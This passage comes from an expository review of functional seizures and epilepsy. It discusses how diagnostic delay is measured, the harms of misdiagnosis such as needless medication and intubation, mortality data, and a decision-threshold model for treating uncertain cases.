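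Other errors occur even when the right information is available. Holton diagnosed epilepsy in children with headaches and behavioural outbursts, and he often disregarded normal EEG reports. Software that read those EEGs correctly would also have reported them as normal, and he could have disregarded those reports too. Chadwick and Smith point to inadequate training, professional isolation and lack of resources as reasons for his errors.

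The conditions a tool can recognise also limit which misdiagnoses it can correct. Syncope accounts for about half of the wrong diagnoses whose real cause Xu and colleagues could identify, and a program that can answer only "epileptic" or "functional" cannot diagnose it correctly. A program that recognises epileptic seizures on video would not correct the diagnosis of the man in alcohol withdrawal, because his seizure was real.

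A tool that flags possible misdiagnoses will also flag some correct diagnoses, and how many depends on how common misdiagnosis is among the people it reviews. Suppose it reviews 1,000 people with an epilepsy diagnosis, flags 80% of the wrong diagnoses and mistakenly flags 10% of the right ones. If 200 of the diagnoses are wrong, it flags 160 of them, along with 80 people who do have epilepsy. If only 50 are wrong, close to the rate among the Dutch children, it flags 40 of them and 95 people who do have epilepsy. If doctors then stopped treatment in response to every alert, they would correct 40 false-positive diagnoses and create 95 cases of missed epilepsy, an error that most of the published rates leave out.

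## How long diagnosis takes and what the delay consists of

Doctors eventually correct many wrong diagnoses, but often only after years. Diagnostic delay is the time from a person's first episode to the correct diagnosis. For functional seizures, papers usually put it at about seven years. Reuber and colleagues found a mean of 7.2 years in 2002, and *Referral odyssey plot to visualize causes of diagnostic delay in functional dissociative seizures* (Konomatsu, Kakisaka and colleagues, 2025) still gives an average of 7. But the median was three to four years in several groups of adults and three months in a group of Chinese children. These studies included different people and timed different intervals, and some reported means while others reported medians.

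### Where the clock starts and stops

The date of the first seizure usually comes from memory, and it is often missing from the record. When Goleva and colleagues checked 50 records of patients with functional seizures, only 32 included it. In *Factors associated with delay to video-EEG in dissociative seizures*, Kerr, Zhang and colleagues (2021) sometimes had only a note of how many years earlier the seizures had begun, and they rounded any delay over three years to a whole year. They excluded people with a mixed diagnosis, whose onset is even harder to date because they may not know which of their early episodes was the first functional seizure.

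Researchers also measure the delay up to different events. Bodde, Lazeron and colleagues (2012), in *Patients with psychogenic non-epileptic seizures referred to a tertiary epilepsy centre*, measured it up to referral and found an average of 4.29 years. Kerr and colleagues measured it up to the first admission for video-EEG monitoring, even if that admission did not settle the diagnosis. Moeller, Rahey and Sadler (2008), in *Delay to diagnosis of psychogenic non-epileptic seizures in an adult epilepsy clinic*, found a mean of 6.6 years until someone had documented a typical attack, whether during monitoring, during a routine EEG or after staff had tried to bring one on with a tuning fork.

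Suppose a man has his first episode in January 2010 and first sees a doctor that July. A neurologist refers him to an epilepsy centre in January 2014. Monitoring in April 2014 records no episodes, but a second admission in January 2016 records a typical one, which confirms the diagnosis. Measured from his first episode, his delay is 4 years to referral, about 4 years and 3 months to the first monitoring, and 6 years to the confirmed diagnosis. Each figure would be six months shorter if measured from his first visit to a doctor.

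Monitoring can also come after the diagnosis. Kerr and colleagues acknowledge that some of their patients already had a probable diagnosis and came for confirmation or a second opinion. *Screening for Psychiatric Comorbidities and Psychotherapeutic Assessment in Inpatient Epilepsy Care* includes 17 monitored patients with functional seizures alone. Nine were newly diagnosed, a median of 1 year after their first seizure. The other eight already had the diagnosis, and their first seizure was a median of 6 years before admission. Counting all 17 admissions as the moment of diagnosis would overstate the delay.

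All these studies look back from the diagnosis, so they exclude people who are still being treated for epilepsy decades after their functional seizures began. The averages may therefore leave out the longest delays. Most of the patients also come from epilepsy centres, and someone whose neurologist recognises functional seizures within weeks may never need monitoring there. Leaving these people out makes the typical delay look longer. Nobody has measured which omission has the larger effect.

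### Why the mean is so much longer than the median

Kerr and colleagues had usable dates for 341 adults monitored at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) between 2006 and 2019. Delays ranged from one day to 52 years, with a median of 3 years and a mean of 8.4 years. The mean is much higher because a few very long delays raise it but barely affect the median.

The slowest quarter of the UCLA patients accounted for at least 58% of all the years of delay in the group. A quarter of the patients waited a year or less, half waited 3 years or less, and three quarters waited 10 years or less. Even if everyone in the three faster quarters had waited as long as those limits allow, the slowest quarter must have waited almost 20 years on average for the overall mean to be 8.4 years.

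Reuber and colleagues' result is usually quoted only as a mean, but *Psychogenic Nonepileptic Seizures*, a review from 2014, also gives the standard deviation, 9.3 years. A standard deviation larger than the mean is a sign of a long upper tail. If the delays followed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the delays form a bell curve, the two numbers would be enough to work out the median:

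median = mean / √(1 + (SD/mean)²) = 7.2 / √(1 + (9.3/7.2)²) ≈ 4.4 years

The true median in Reuber and colleagues' group was probably lower than the formula gives, because a log-normal curve includes some delays longer than a patient could live. For the same reason, a log-normal curve fitted to the median and quartiles of the UCLA delays would have a mean of about 13 years, well above the actual 8.4. If the median in Reuber and colleagues' group was the same fraction of the mean as at UCLA, it was about 2.6 years.

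Other studies of adults found similar median delays. Asadi-Pooya and Tinker (2017) found a median of 3 years among 49 adults in an American monitoring unit, according to MDedge's *Why is Psychogenic Nonepileptic Seizure Diagnosis Missed?* Volbers, Walther and colleagues (2022), in *Psychogenic nonepileptic seizures*, found a median of 3.7 years among 99 patients in Erlangen, Germany, a quarter of whom had waited about 10 years or more. About half of the patients studied by Bodde and colleagues were referred within two years, though the average was more than four years. Kerr and colleagues conclude that delays have hardly changed since 1991, with medians of 3 to 4 years and averages of 4.3 to 8.6 years.

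Children seem to get the diagnosis much sooner. *Clinical Classifications of Children With Psychogenic Non-epileptic Seizure* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) covers 88 children aged 5 to 14 at a Beijing hospital. The median delay was 90 days, though the longest was six years. Of these children, 55% had taken anti-seizure medication. *Psychogenic non-epileptic seizures in youth* reports a median delay of 8 weeks and a mean of about 27 weeks in another group of about 60 young patients.

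Some of this difference comes from who can be in the sample. A study on a children's ward cannot include a delay of 20 years, because the patient would by then be an adult. Age limits also affect studies of adults. Moeller and colleagues and Kerr and colleagues both found longer delays in people whose seizures had started younger. But someone whose functional seizures began at age 10 and who first reaches a monitoring unit for adults has waited at least eight years, while children whose doctors recognised the problem quickly may never go there. Early onset may still slow diagnosis, but part of the association comes from how the researchers found their patients.

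| Study | Patients | Interval | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuber and colleagues, 2002 | People with functional seizures | Onset to diagnosis | Mean 7.2 years |
| Moeller and colleagues | 87 at an adult epilepsy clinic | First attack to confirmed diagnosis | Mean 6.6 years |
| Goleva and colleagues | 32 at a US university hospital | Onset to diagnosis | Mean 6.6 years |
| Bodde and colleagues | 90 at an epilepsy centre | Onset to referral | Mean 4.29 years, about half within 2 years |
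| Asadi-Pooya and Tinker, 2017 | 49 adults in a US monitoring unit | Time to correct diagnosis | Median 3 years |
| Kerr and colleagues, 2021 | 341 adults in a US monitoring unit | First seizure to first monitoring | Median 3 years, mean 8.4 |
| Volbers and colleagues | 99 patients in Erlangen | First episode to diagnosis | Median 3.7 years |
| Zhang and colleagues | 88 children in Beijing | Onset to diagnosis | Median 90 days |

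### Does a drug that seems to work prolong the delay?

Patients and doctors have less reason to question an epilepsy diagnosis if the seizures become rarer after a new drug. *Diagnostic delay in psychogenic seizures and the association with anti-seizure medication trials* (Kerr, Janio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether this apparent response lengthens the delay. The researchers took dates, drugs and seizure frequencies from the records of 297 consecutive patients in whom video-EEG had confirmed functional seizures. The geometric mean delay, which is less affected by very long delays, was 2.8 years (confidence interval 2.2 to 3.5), compared with an ordinary mean of 8.4 years.

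Many patients appeared to respond to a drug, but they did not wait significantly longer for a diagnosis than the others (p = 0.38). Each drug tried added at least four months to the typical delay. Kerr and colleagues concluded that doctors had kept trying drugs that were not working, and that the findings support the guideline to refer patients after two drugs have failed.

The result counts against the idea that wrong diagnoses persist mainly because treatment appears to work, though it cannot exclude a small effect. The finding about the number of drugs is harder to interpret. Each new drug trial takes time and can delay a referral, but people who have had seizures for longer have also had more time to try drugs, so they would probably have tried more even if no trial had delayed a referral.

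### Which patients wait longest

For the 2021 study, Kerr and colleagues started with 76 facts about the patients' seizures, health and circumstances. They repeatedly removed the least significant one until 12 were left, each with a p-value below 5%. Because the model uses the natural logarithm of the delay, each factor multiplies the delay instead of adding a fixed number of years. For example, the coefficient for a history of physical abuse is 0.75, so such a history is associated with a delay roughly twice as long (e^0.75 ≈ 2.1) as that of an otherwise similar patient.

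| Factor | Coefficient | Delay multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| History of physical abuse | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| Seizures described as at maximal severity when they occur | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| Each additional type of seizure | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| Each additional anti-seizure drug tried | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| Each medicine for a condition other than seizures or mental illness | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| In work or education | −1.05 | 0.35 |
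| Current smoking | −0.95 | 0.4 |
| Migraine | −0.76 | 0.5 |
| Eyes closed during seizures | −0.56 | 0.6 |
| Muscle twitching during seizures | −0.54 | 0.6 |
| Seizures ten times as frequent | −0.14 per log unit | 0.7 |
| Onset ten years later in life | −0.04 per year | 0.7 |

Some of these associations are plausibly causal. Frequent seizures are hard to ignore, and doctors who hear that a patient's eyes were closed may suspect functional seizures and refer sooner. The abuse result is less obvious, but Kerr and colleagues suggest that people with a history of abuse may put off seeking care, or that their doctors may deal first with pain and other conditions that often accompany such a history. They think the result probably applies to sexual abuse too, because physical and sexual abuse often occur together and the elimination method tends to keep only one of two related factors.

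Employment may be a result of shorter delay rather than a cause of it. Kerr and colleagues propose that working patients have better insurance, or that doctors feel more urgency about getting them back to their jobs. But the records describe patients around the time of monitoring, when many had already had seizures for years and could have lost their jobs because of them. The same objection applies to the number of drugs and perhaps to the number of seizure types. Kerr and colleagues also warn that picking factors in this way can exaggerate the effect of each one. The study doesn't independently confirm the 2016 result about drugs, because the two studies share some patients.

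Other studies have had mixed success in finding predictors of delay. According to *Psychogenic Nonepileptic Seizures*, epileptiform discharges between episodes are associated with a longer delay, as one would expect if an abnormal EEG convinces doctors that the patient has epilepsy. However, Moeller and colleagues found no effect of EEG abnormalities. Asadi-Pooya and Tinker found that only a history of head trauma distinguished late diagnoses from early ones, but Kerr and colleagues could not reproduce this in a much larger group, using three definitions of head injury. In Erlangen, patients with functional seizures alone who reported biting their tongue had waited a median of 7.9 years, compared with 3.2 years for the others. Tongue biting may have misled their doctors, but patients with a longer history of seizures have also had more opportunities to bite their tongue.

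The evidence on how earlier psychiatric care relates to diagnostic delay is contradictory, partly because of how one paper cites another. Kerr and colleagues cite Bodde and colleagues as finding that patients with more psychological complaints and treatments waited longer. Bodde and colleagues' own summary reports the opposite. The half of patients who reached the centre within two years had more of both, and the summary describes them as more active in having their symptoms examined and seeking treatment.

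### Epilepsy can take a long time to diagnose too

In epilepsy, the measured delay often begins before a diagnosis is possible. Someone who has a first seizure in March and a second in October may get a correct diagnosis after seven months without any doctor having made a mistake. But many patients wait much longer once a diagnosis is possible. *Impact of Diagnostic Delay on Seizure Outcome in Newly Diagnosed Focal Epilepsy* (2020) followed 176 people from drug trials in Kuopio, Finland, and 135 of them (77%) had had more than two seizures before treatment.

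Diagnosis is often delayed because the patient has not gone to a doctor. Hogan's *Delay of Treatment, After Diagnosis, as a Contributor to the “Treatment Gap” in Epilepsy* describes a study of 220 adults in Melbourne who sought help for an epileptic seizure. Of these, 41% had had earlier events, and 14% had waited more than two years since the first. Among those with earlier events, the median delay was 8.7 months. The median for the whole group was practically zero, because the other 59% came after their first event. Most of the early seizures for which people had not sought help were non-convulsive or had disrupted their lives little.

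The Human Epilepsy Project has the most detailed evidence on nonmotor seizures, which involve no obvious movement and may consist only of an odd sensation, a sound or sudden fear. Between 2012 and 2017, it enrolled people at 34 sites in several countries within four months of their starting treatment for newly diagnosed focal epilepsy. Many had begun with nonmotor seizures. Practical Neurology's *Diagnostic Delay for Focal Epilepsy Is Significantly Longer in Children and Adolescents* (2021) reports that the median time to diagnosis was 340 days for people whose seizures began before they were 18 and 207 days for the rest. Among people who had only nonmotor seizures, the means were much longer, at 1,019 days for the younger-onset group and 519 days for the rest.

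*Delayed diagnosis in adolescent onset focal epilepsy* (Ferrer, Jandhyala and colleagues, 2025) covers 152 of the participants, whose seizures had begun by the age of 21. Seventy of them waited more than a year for a diagnosis, and the median delay among those 70 was 4.4 years. The other 82 were diagnosed within a year, so the median for the whole group was less than a year. Nonmotor seizures had come first in 79% of those who waited longer than a year and in 40% of the others. Of everyone who began with nonmotor seizures, 70% went undiagnosed until they also had seizures with movement.

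Some of these young people had seen a doctor early on but received the wrong explanation. In *Unraveling the Diagnostic Odyssey of Children with Non-motor Focal Epilepsy*, Jandhyala, Greenwood and colleagues had detailed records for 36 participants aged 11 to 18 with nonmotor seizures. The median diagnostic delay was 9 months, and the longest was 10 years. Seventeen participants received a different diagnosis before epilepsy. Five were told that they had fainted, four that they were dehydrated, four that they had a psychiatric condition, and a few that their episodes were psychogenic.

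Seizures with visible movements can still be diagnosed late if the movements are brief and unfamiliar. For the 62 children in *Late-onset epileptic spasms*, the median delay was 8 months, and four of them had the wrong diagnosis for 4 to 9 years. The correct diagnosis usually came after someone reviewed a home video or recorded the spasms on video-EEG.

Functional seizures seem to take longer to diagnose than epilepsy in most patients, although no study reviewed here timed the two in the same way. The nearest comparison comes from a study cited in *Iatrogenic harm in functional neurological disorder*, which found a median diagnostic delay of 48 months for functional neurological disorders of all kinds and 12 months for other neurological disorders. One likely reason for the longer delay in functional seizures is that patients have often already been diagnosed with epilepsy, and someone has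 to doubt that diagnosis before it can be corrected.

### Where the years go

Between the first episode and effective treatment, the patient has to see a doctor, the doctor has to refer them to a specialist, somebody has to question the first diagnosis, the hospital has to find a bed for monitoring, and someone has to explain the result and arrange treatment. Most studies give only the total delay, but Konomatsu and colleagues charted several of these steps separately. For each of 50 Japanese adults with functional seizures, their chart marks the first episode, the first visit to a doctor who does not specialise in epilepsy, the first visit to one who does, and the first monitoring admission.

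People with functional seizures often reach a doctor quickly, because convulsions and collapses frighten bystanders into calling an ambulance. *Frequency and characteristics of functional neurological disorder in the emergency department* reports that staff at one hospital initially classified 645 cases as seizures, of which 88 (14%) eventually received a functional diagnosis. In nonmotor epilepsy, by contrast, much of the delay can come before the first appointment, and software that reads hospital notes or EEGs cannot shorten that part.

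*Psychogenic nonepileptic seizures in US veterans* (Salinsky, Spencer and colleagues, 2011) matched each of 50 veterans with functional seizures to the next civilian with the same diagnosis in the same monitoring unit. The average delay was 60.5 months for the veterans and 12.5 months for the civilians. Since both groups ended up in the same unit, most of the four-year difference probably arose before they got there, which suggests that this is the longest stage of the delay. The veterans had also had four times as much anti-seizure treatment, though their longer delays left more time for it. Doctors had thought that 58% of the veterans had seizures caused by a brain injury, which may explain why nobody questioned the epilepsy diagnosis.

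*Video-EEG/polygraphy in status epilepticus* describes a 65-year-old woman whose doctors took ten years to question her diagnosis. She had started shaking during a routine EEG, and without video her doctors mistook the electrical traces of her movements for epileptic activity and prescribed valproate. The episodes continued, and neurologists at one emergency department after another kept the diagnosis, raised her doses and added drugs. She had video-EEG monitoring only after a decade of sedation and weight gain. She had access to neurologists throughout, and more appointments of the same kind would probably not have helped.

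The wait for monitoring was short by comparison. UCLA usually admitted patients one to three months after referral, which is about 1% to 3% of the mean delay of 8.4 years. The wait may be longer elsewhere, since Los Angeles has several epilepsy centres. EpiScreen, software that reads clinical notes, is projected to save 8 to 12 weeks before monitoring. That is about 2% to 3% of the mean delay of 7.2 years that Reuber and colleagues found, and about as long as the wait at UCLA.

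A tool could save far more time by prompting doctors to reconsider old diagnoses. Kerr and colleagues mention a goal of identifying functional seizures within two years. If every UCLA patient who waited longer had reached monitoring at two years, the mean delay would have dropped from 8.4 years to 1.75 at most. This is a best case, because any tool would miss some patients and flag others who do have epilepsy. The tool would have to search the records of patients whose doctors don't doubt the diagnosis, since one that runs only when a doctor asks for help would miss many of those who wait longest. The search could start with a simple count of prescriptions. The average UCLA patient was on a third anti-seizure drug, so a count would have picked out many of them under the existing rule to refer patients after two drugs fail.

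Patients may also wait for treatment after a correct diagnosis. Kerr and colleagues calculate that patients in CODES, a British trial of therapy for functional seizures, could wait up to five months, because they could enter the trial up to eight weeks after diagnosis and had their psychiatrist's appointment three months after that. Some patients also stay on anti-seizure medication for years after diagnosis. The Erlangen centre advised patients with functional seizures alone to come off it, but when Volbers and colleagues surveyed 63 of them, typically more than three years after diagnosis, 19 (30%) were still taking it.

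## The harm done by each kind of diagnostic error

Anti-seizure medication can cause side effects in people with functional seizures, without the benefit it has in epilepsy. When doctors miss epilepsy, the patient keeps having seizures that a drug might have stopped. A doctor who cannot tell which condition a patient has must risk one of these errors, so it helps to know how harmful each is.

### Years on the wrong treatment

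According to the review *A Seizure by Any Other Name*, most people with functional seizures take anti-seizure drugs for at least a year before the correct diagnosis. *Iatrogenic harm in functional neurological disorder* cites a group of 288 patients, of whom 154 (53%) were taking such drugs and only 32 (11%) also had epilepsy. A few of the others may have needed them for pain or unstable mood. One South African patient said the medication "makes you feel really clumsy and confused". Older people are prone to falls and delirium on these drugs, and children with functional seizures have used them in suicide attempts. In another study, 13 patients had a vagus nerve stimulator, an implant that sends electrical pulses to the brain through a nerve in the neck, for seizures that video-EEG later showed to be entirely functional.

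Some anti-seizure drugs, especially valproate, can harm a baby exposed to them before birth. A woman who doesn't have epilepsy takes that risk without any benefit, and some women have reportedly stayed on these drugs even after their doctors withdrew the diagnosis. The diagnosis itself can also affect major life decisions. One patient made career choices and decided against having children because of the supposed epilepsy. After learning years later that the seizures were functional, the patient said, "I felt I had been cheated and wanted my life back again."

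Losses of work and driving are harder to attribute to the misdiagnosis. Pretorius cites a study in which people with functional seizures most often named driving restrictions and medication side effects as barriers to a social life. But functional seizures also make it hard to drive or keep a job, so some of these losses would have occurred even with the right diagnosis.

The same problem affects cost estimates. *A Seizure by Any Other Name* uses a 1998 study to put an American patient's medical costs at about $24,300 a year in 2017 prices. That comes to about $175,000 over the often-quoted mean delay of 7.2 years, or $73,000 over a median delay of three years. Both totals overstate the cost of the error, because a correctly diagnosed patient also needs care.

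### Functional seizures treated as status epilepticus

Status epilepticus kills about one in five patients, according to *Pharmacotherapy and intensive care aspects of status epilepticus*, a German review. Emergency staff therefore give a benzodiazepine within minutes, then a second drug if the seizure continues, and finally intubate and anaesthetise the patient. Functional seizures often last longer than epileptic ones and respond poorly to these drugs, so a patient can go through all of these treatments without anyone reconsidering the diagnosis.

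The best data on what happens to such patients come from *Misdiagnosis of prolonged psychogenic non-epileptic seizures as status epilepticus* (Jungilligens, Michaelis and Popkirov, 2021), which reanalysed individual records from two American trials. RAMPART compared two ways of giving a first benzodiazepine before patients reached hospital. ESETT compared levetiracetam, fosphenytoin and valproate in people whose seizures had continued despite benzodiazepines. Of the patients aged eight or over, 79 (8%) turned out to have functional seizures. Among those aged 15 to 29, the proportion was one in five (38 of 189). The 79 patients came from 39 centres, so a few careless hospitals cannot explain the mistakes.

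| Patients with functional seizures | RAMPART (first drug) | ESETT (second drug) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 46 | 33 |
| Episode continued after the trial drug | 14 (30%) at 10 minutes or on arrival | 9 (27%) at 20 minutes |
| Deeply sedated or unrousable at one hour | Not reported | 9 (27%) |
| Admitted to intensive care | 7 (15%) | 10 (30%) |
| Had at least one adverse event | 12 (26%) | 11 (33%) |
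| Intubated after an adverse event | 1 | 2 |

The adverse-event rates probably overstate the harm done by the trial drugs. The RAMPART investigators thought only one of 17 events, a case of depressed breathing that led to intubation, was possibly due to the treatment. The ESETT investigators attributed four of 13 events to the drugs, including low blood pressure and itching. Some of the nine "deeply sedated" patients may also have been unresponsive because of the functional seizure. Even so, up to a third of the patients with functional seizures went to intensive care, most for about a day, when they needed calm and reassurance.

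In *Intubation for Psychogenic Non-Epileptic Attacks*, Viarasilpa, Panyavachiraporn and colleagues (2020) reviewed 80 adults without epilepsy who were admitted to a Detroit hospital through an emergency department and had functional seizures confirmed by video-EEG. Doctors had intubated 12 of them (15%), 11 at another hospital before transfer. The rate was much lower in an earlier analysis of RAMPART, where 2 of 83 people with non-epileptic episodes were intubated. The Detroit rate is higher partly because the sample left out people who recovered quickly and went home.

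The intubated patients in Detroit had received a median benzodiazepine dose equivalent to 30 mg of diazepam, compared with 10 mg for the others. Three of the 12 had complications such as infection or dangerously low blood pressure, as did 3 of the other 68. The drugs may have caused some of the intubations by suppressing breathing or consciousness. But the intubated patients had convulsed for longer, and doctors may have given some of the benzodiazepines to make intubation easier. Nobody in this group died. Viarasilpa and colleagues cite a separate case in which a patient with functional seizures died of an allergic reaction to the muscle relaxant used for intubation.

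Spierer and Herskovitz (2025), in *Status non-epilepticus*, suggest that doctors consider functional seizures when a convulsion does not stop with medication. They describe 13 such episodes in eight patients, and eight of the episodes ended in intubation. The advice is sensible, but a drug's failure is only weak evidence of a functional seizure by itself. Functional seizures made up 7% of patients in the RAMPART trial, which tested the first drug given, and only about 10% in the ESETT trial, which enrolled only patients in whom the first drug had failed.

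Bacchi, Verghese and Slee (2024), in *Minimising harm*, dispute that treating for status epilepticus is the safest choice when doctors are unsure. They describe a 25-year-old man, taking two drugs for epilepsy, who became unresponsive in the emergency department. His eyes were closed, and his limb movements waxed and waned for more than five minutes. Staff kept him safe and gave him no drugs, and he recovered after ten minutes. If they had relied on the epilepsy diagnosis in his records, they might well have sedated him.

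### Deaths among people with functional seizures

People with functional seizures die earlier than others. *Mortality in patients with psychogenic nonepileptic seizures* (Nightscales, McCartney and colleagues, 2020) linked the records of three Melbourne hospitals to the national death index. Among 674 patients with functional seizures, 55 had died, 2.5 times the number expected from the general population (confidence interval 2.0 to 3.3). For those under 30 the ratio was about eight, but the interval was wide (3.4 to 19.8). The University of Michigan's *Death rate higher than expected for patients with functional, nonepileptic seizures* reports a similar excess, based on 11 deaths among 700 patients.

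The studies compare people who have functional seizures with people who do not, so they don't measure how much misdiagnosis contributes to these deaths. Some specialists suspect that needless treatment plays a part. To isolate the effect of the error, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors recognised the condition early with similar patients who spent years with the wrong diagnosis.

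In *Influence of comorbidity on mortality in patients with epilepsy and psychogenic nonepileptic seizures*, Tan, Pearce and colleagues (2023) found that 176 patients in Melbourne had 3.5 times the usual risk of death, which fell to 2.15 times after adjustment for other conditions. They conclude that those conditions appear to explain the excess. However, the confidence interval for the adjusted figure runs from 0.77 to 6.04, so the true risk could be normal or six times as high.

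*Mortality in functional seizures* (Kanaan, Berlot and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, covering 32,854 patients in an international database of health records. Their risk of death was about twice that of people without seizures and half that of people with epilepsy. The first comparison matched people only on age, sex, white race and mood disorders. When the researchers matched on 31 characteristics within ten-year age bands, the risk was 1.6 to 1.8 times as high in most bands and 2.6 times as high for people in their forties. Everyone in the comparison group had had a medical check-up that found nothing wrong, so they may have been unusually healthy. The database also had no information on income. Some excess risk probably remains after allowing for other illnesses, but its size is uncertain.

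Kanaan and colleagues had no data on causes of death, and recorded causes are hard to interpret even when they are available. In the Melbourne group, "epilepsy" was the recorded cause of 24% of the deaths. The doctor who filled in the certificate may have copied an old diagnosis, or the patient may have had epilepsy that monitoring had missed. Jungilligens and colleagues raise a third possibility, that emergency treatment for a supposed epileptic seizure killed some of these people. In a 2023 paper, *Psychogenic Nonepileptic Seizures*, Carlson argues that scalp EEG misses epilepsy often enough to explain the high death rate. This is a minority view, and it fits poorly with the follow-up studies in which few functional diagnoses turned out to be wrong, but missed epilepsy could explain some of the deaths.

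Suicide accounted for 20% of the Melbourne deaths before the age of 50. In Michigan, everyone who died had a serious illness, and the causes of death included stroke and cancer. An earlier diagnosis would not have prevented a cancer but might have prevented a suicide, although these records cannot confirm that. Prescriptions also make the effect of diagnosis on deaths harder to judge. In *The prevalence of comorbidities in people with psychogenic non-epileptic seizures (2013–2023)* (2025), 48.6% of patients had received opioids within five years and 63.5% had received benzodiazepines or similar sleeping pills. Either can be fatal in overdose, and doctors may have prescribed them for pain or insomnia.

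### What a correct diagnosis changes

The harm of a false-positive diagnosis includes only what the right diagnosis would have improved. The German review of status epilepticus cites an observational study in which, after a correct functional diagnosis, emergency department visits fell by 94% and hospital admissions stopped. But patients tend to reach monitoring when their seizures are at their worst, so some improvement would probably have come anyway. Some patients may also have stopped going to the hospital that gave them an unwelcome diagnosis. In the database that Kanaan and colleagues used, people with functional seizures disappeared from the records after a median of 516 days, compared with 1,163 days for people without seizures.

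The seizures themselves respond less reliably. *A Seizure by Any Other Name* reports that patients are about three times as likely to become seizure-free within three months if they receive a sympathetic explanation and cognitive behavioural therapy, but that some get worse on hearing the diagnosis. In the much larger CODES trial, adding therapy to standard care did not significantly reduce monthly seizures after a year. Two of the 12 intubated patients in Detroit were back in hospital with another functional seizure within 30 days, although video-EEG had established the diagnosis.

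### What happens when doctors miss epilepsy

People with epilepsy usually have a few seizures before diagnosis, and some have many. In *Anxiety and Depression in Newly Diagnosed Epilepsy*, the median was 3 and the mean was 42. Seizures without visible movement often progress to convulsions, according to *Treatment gaps in epilepsy*.

A convulsion can injure or kill. *Epilepsy in low- to middle-income countries* lists burns, head injuries, drowning, status epilepticus and sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), for which doctors can find no other cause. Missed epilepsy can also hurt other people. *Video event data recording of a taxi driver used for diagnosis* describes a taxi driver whose doctors recognised his epilepsy from in-car footage of a crash. The report cites a review that placed epilepsy among eight conditions that raise the risk of a crash by 2.1 to 5 times. Established treatments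 can bring that risk back to normal.

Nobody knows exactly how many deaths come from leaving epilepsy untreated. *The burden of epilepsy and unmet need in people with focal seizures* reports that people with epilepsy die at 1.6 to 3.0 times the normal rate in rich countries and 19.8 times (confidence interval 9.7 to 45.1) in poorer ones. Lack of treatment probably explains part of the gap, but the causes of epilepsy and the quality of emergency care also differ. Even the lower figures don't measure the effect of a missed diagnosis, because they include people on treatment and people who died of the tumour or stroke that caused their seizures. Their range also includes the rate found for functional seizures, 2.5 times normal, so overall death rates cannot show which error is worse.

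Many people with epilepsy recover without treatment. *Diagnosis and Classification of Pediatric Epilepsy in Sub-Saharan Africa* cites a study from Ecuador which estimated that at least half of untreated patients went into remission. This makes the benefit of early treatment easy to overestimate. In *The impact of the new definition of epilepsy on diagnosis*, doctors who used the ILAE's current definition diagnosed and treated many patients, few of whom had further seizures within a year. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the drugs worked or whether many of these patients would have stayed well without them.

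### When to treat an uncertain case as epilepsy

A doctor does not need to be sure of epilepsy, or even to think it likely, before treating it. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has epilepsy, *h* the harm of treating someone who does not have it, and *m* the harm of leaving epilepsy untreated. Because treatment has side effects and sometimes fails, *m* should include only the harm that treatment would have prevented. Treating everyone with the same probability does an average harm of (1 − *p*) × *h*, and treating nobody does an average harm of *p* × *m*. Treatment is the better choice when

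*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *h*, or equivalently *p* > *h* / (*h* + *m*)

If missing epilepsy is four times as bad as treating someone who doesn't have it (*m* = 4*h*), the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. Among 1,000 patients who each have a 30% chance of epilepsy, treating everyone harms 700 people by one unit each, while treating nobody harms 300 people by four units each, or 1,200 in total. If the chance is only 10%, treating everyone causes 900 units of harm and treating nobody causes 400.

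This threshold differs from the 60% in the ILAE's definition, which is a risk of another seizure. The threshold also depends on the patient. Suppose the neurologist puts the chance of epilepsy at 30% for the 28-year-old woman who collapsed in a supermarket. The figures below are invented, and one unit equals the harm of treating her needlessly when she is not pregnant.

| Patient | *h* | *m* | Threshold |
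|---|---|---|---|
| The woman, not pregnant | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Pregnant, offered a drug with a high risk to the baby | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| Pregnant, offered a safer drug | 1.5 | 5 | 23% |
| A taxi driver who would get sick pay while off the road | 1.5 | 12 | 11% |
| A taxi driver who would lose his living | 3 | 12 | 20% |

If the woman has a 30% chance of epilepsy, the neurologist should treat her unless she is pregnant, in which case the answer depends on the drug. Pregnancy raises *m* as well as *h*, because a convulsion could injure the baby too. For the taxi driver, *m* is high because he could kill someone if he keeps driving with untreated epilepsy. That alone would lower his threshold, but if the diagnosis would end his career, *h* rises too and the threshold returns to 20%. The neurologist can also ask him to stop driving until monitoring is complete, without prescribing anything.

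In an emergency, the threshold differs for each treatment step. Suppose that untreated status does 19 units of harm, a needless benzodiazepine dose does 1, and a needless intubation does 19. The threshold is then 5% for the first dose and 50% for intubation. A 20-year-old in one of the trials had roughly an 80% chance of being in true status, well above both thresholds. If that patient resisted a doctor's attempt to open their eyes, and the sign were as informative as it was in Mostar, the chance would fall to about 15%. The first dose would still be justified, but intubation would not. The Mostar sample was small, so the 15% is only illustrative, but it supports the advice of Jungilligens and colleagues to re-examine the patient before each escalation.

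Doctors weigh the harms of the two errors whenever they decide whether to treat, even if they never make the comparison explicit. One who treats similar patients at a 30% chance of epilepsy, but not at 10%, is acting as if missing epilepsy were between about 2.3 and 9 times as bad as treating someone who doesn't have it. Harms as different as a birth defect, a lost licence and a drowning are hard to put on one scale. Nobody has measured *h* and *m* in the same patients, patients value these outcomes differently, and some of the harm falls on a baby or a stranger in another car.

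A doctor can allow for the disagreement by using a range. If reasonable estimates of *m* run from two to nine times *h*, the threshold lies between 10% and 33%. Below 10%, everyone in that range would withhold treatment, and above 33%, everyone would give it. Between the two, the decision should depend on the patient's priorities, and the doctor has most reason to look for a third option, such as waiting for monitoring. A trial of medication is a poor test for epilepsy. *A Seizure by Any Other Name* cites a study in which 46.8% of people who had only functional seizures improved or became seizure-free on anti-seizure drugs.

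### The threshold inside a label

If a program prints "epileptic" when the probability of epilepsy is above 50% and "functional" when it is below, its designers have in effect decided that the two errors are equally bad. The program would print "functional" for the woman with a 30% chance of epilepsy, although her threshold is 20% when she is not pregnant. A cut-off of 20% would fix this, but the program would then print "epileptic" even if she were pregnant and the only available drug were dangerous to the baby, in which case her threshold should be 38%.

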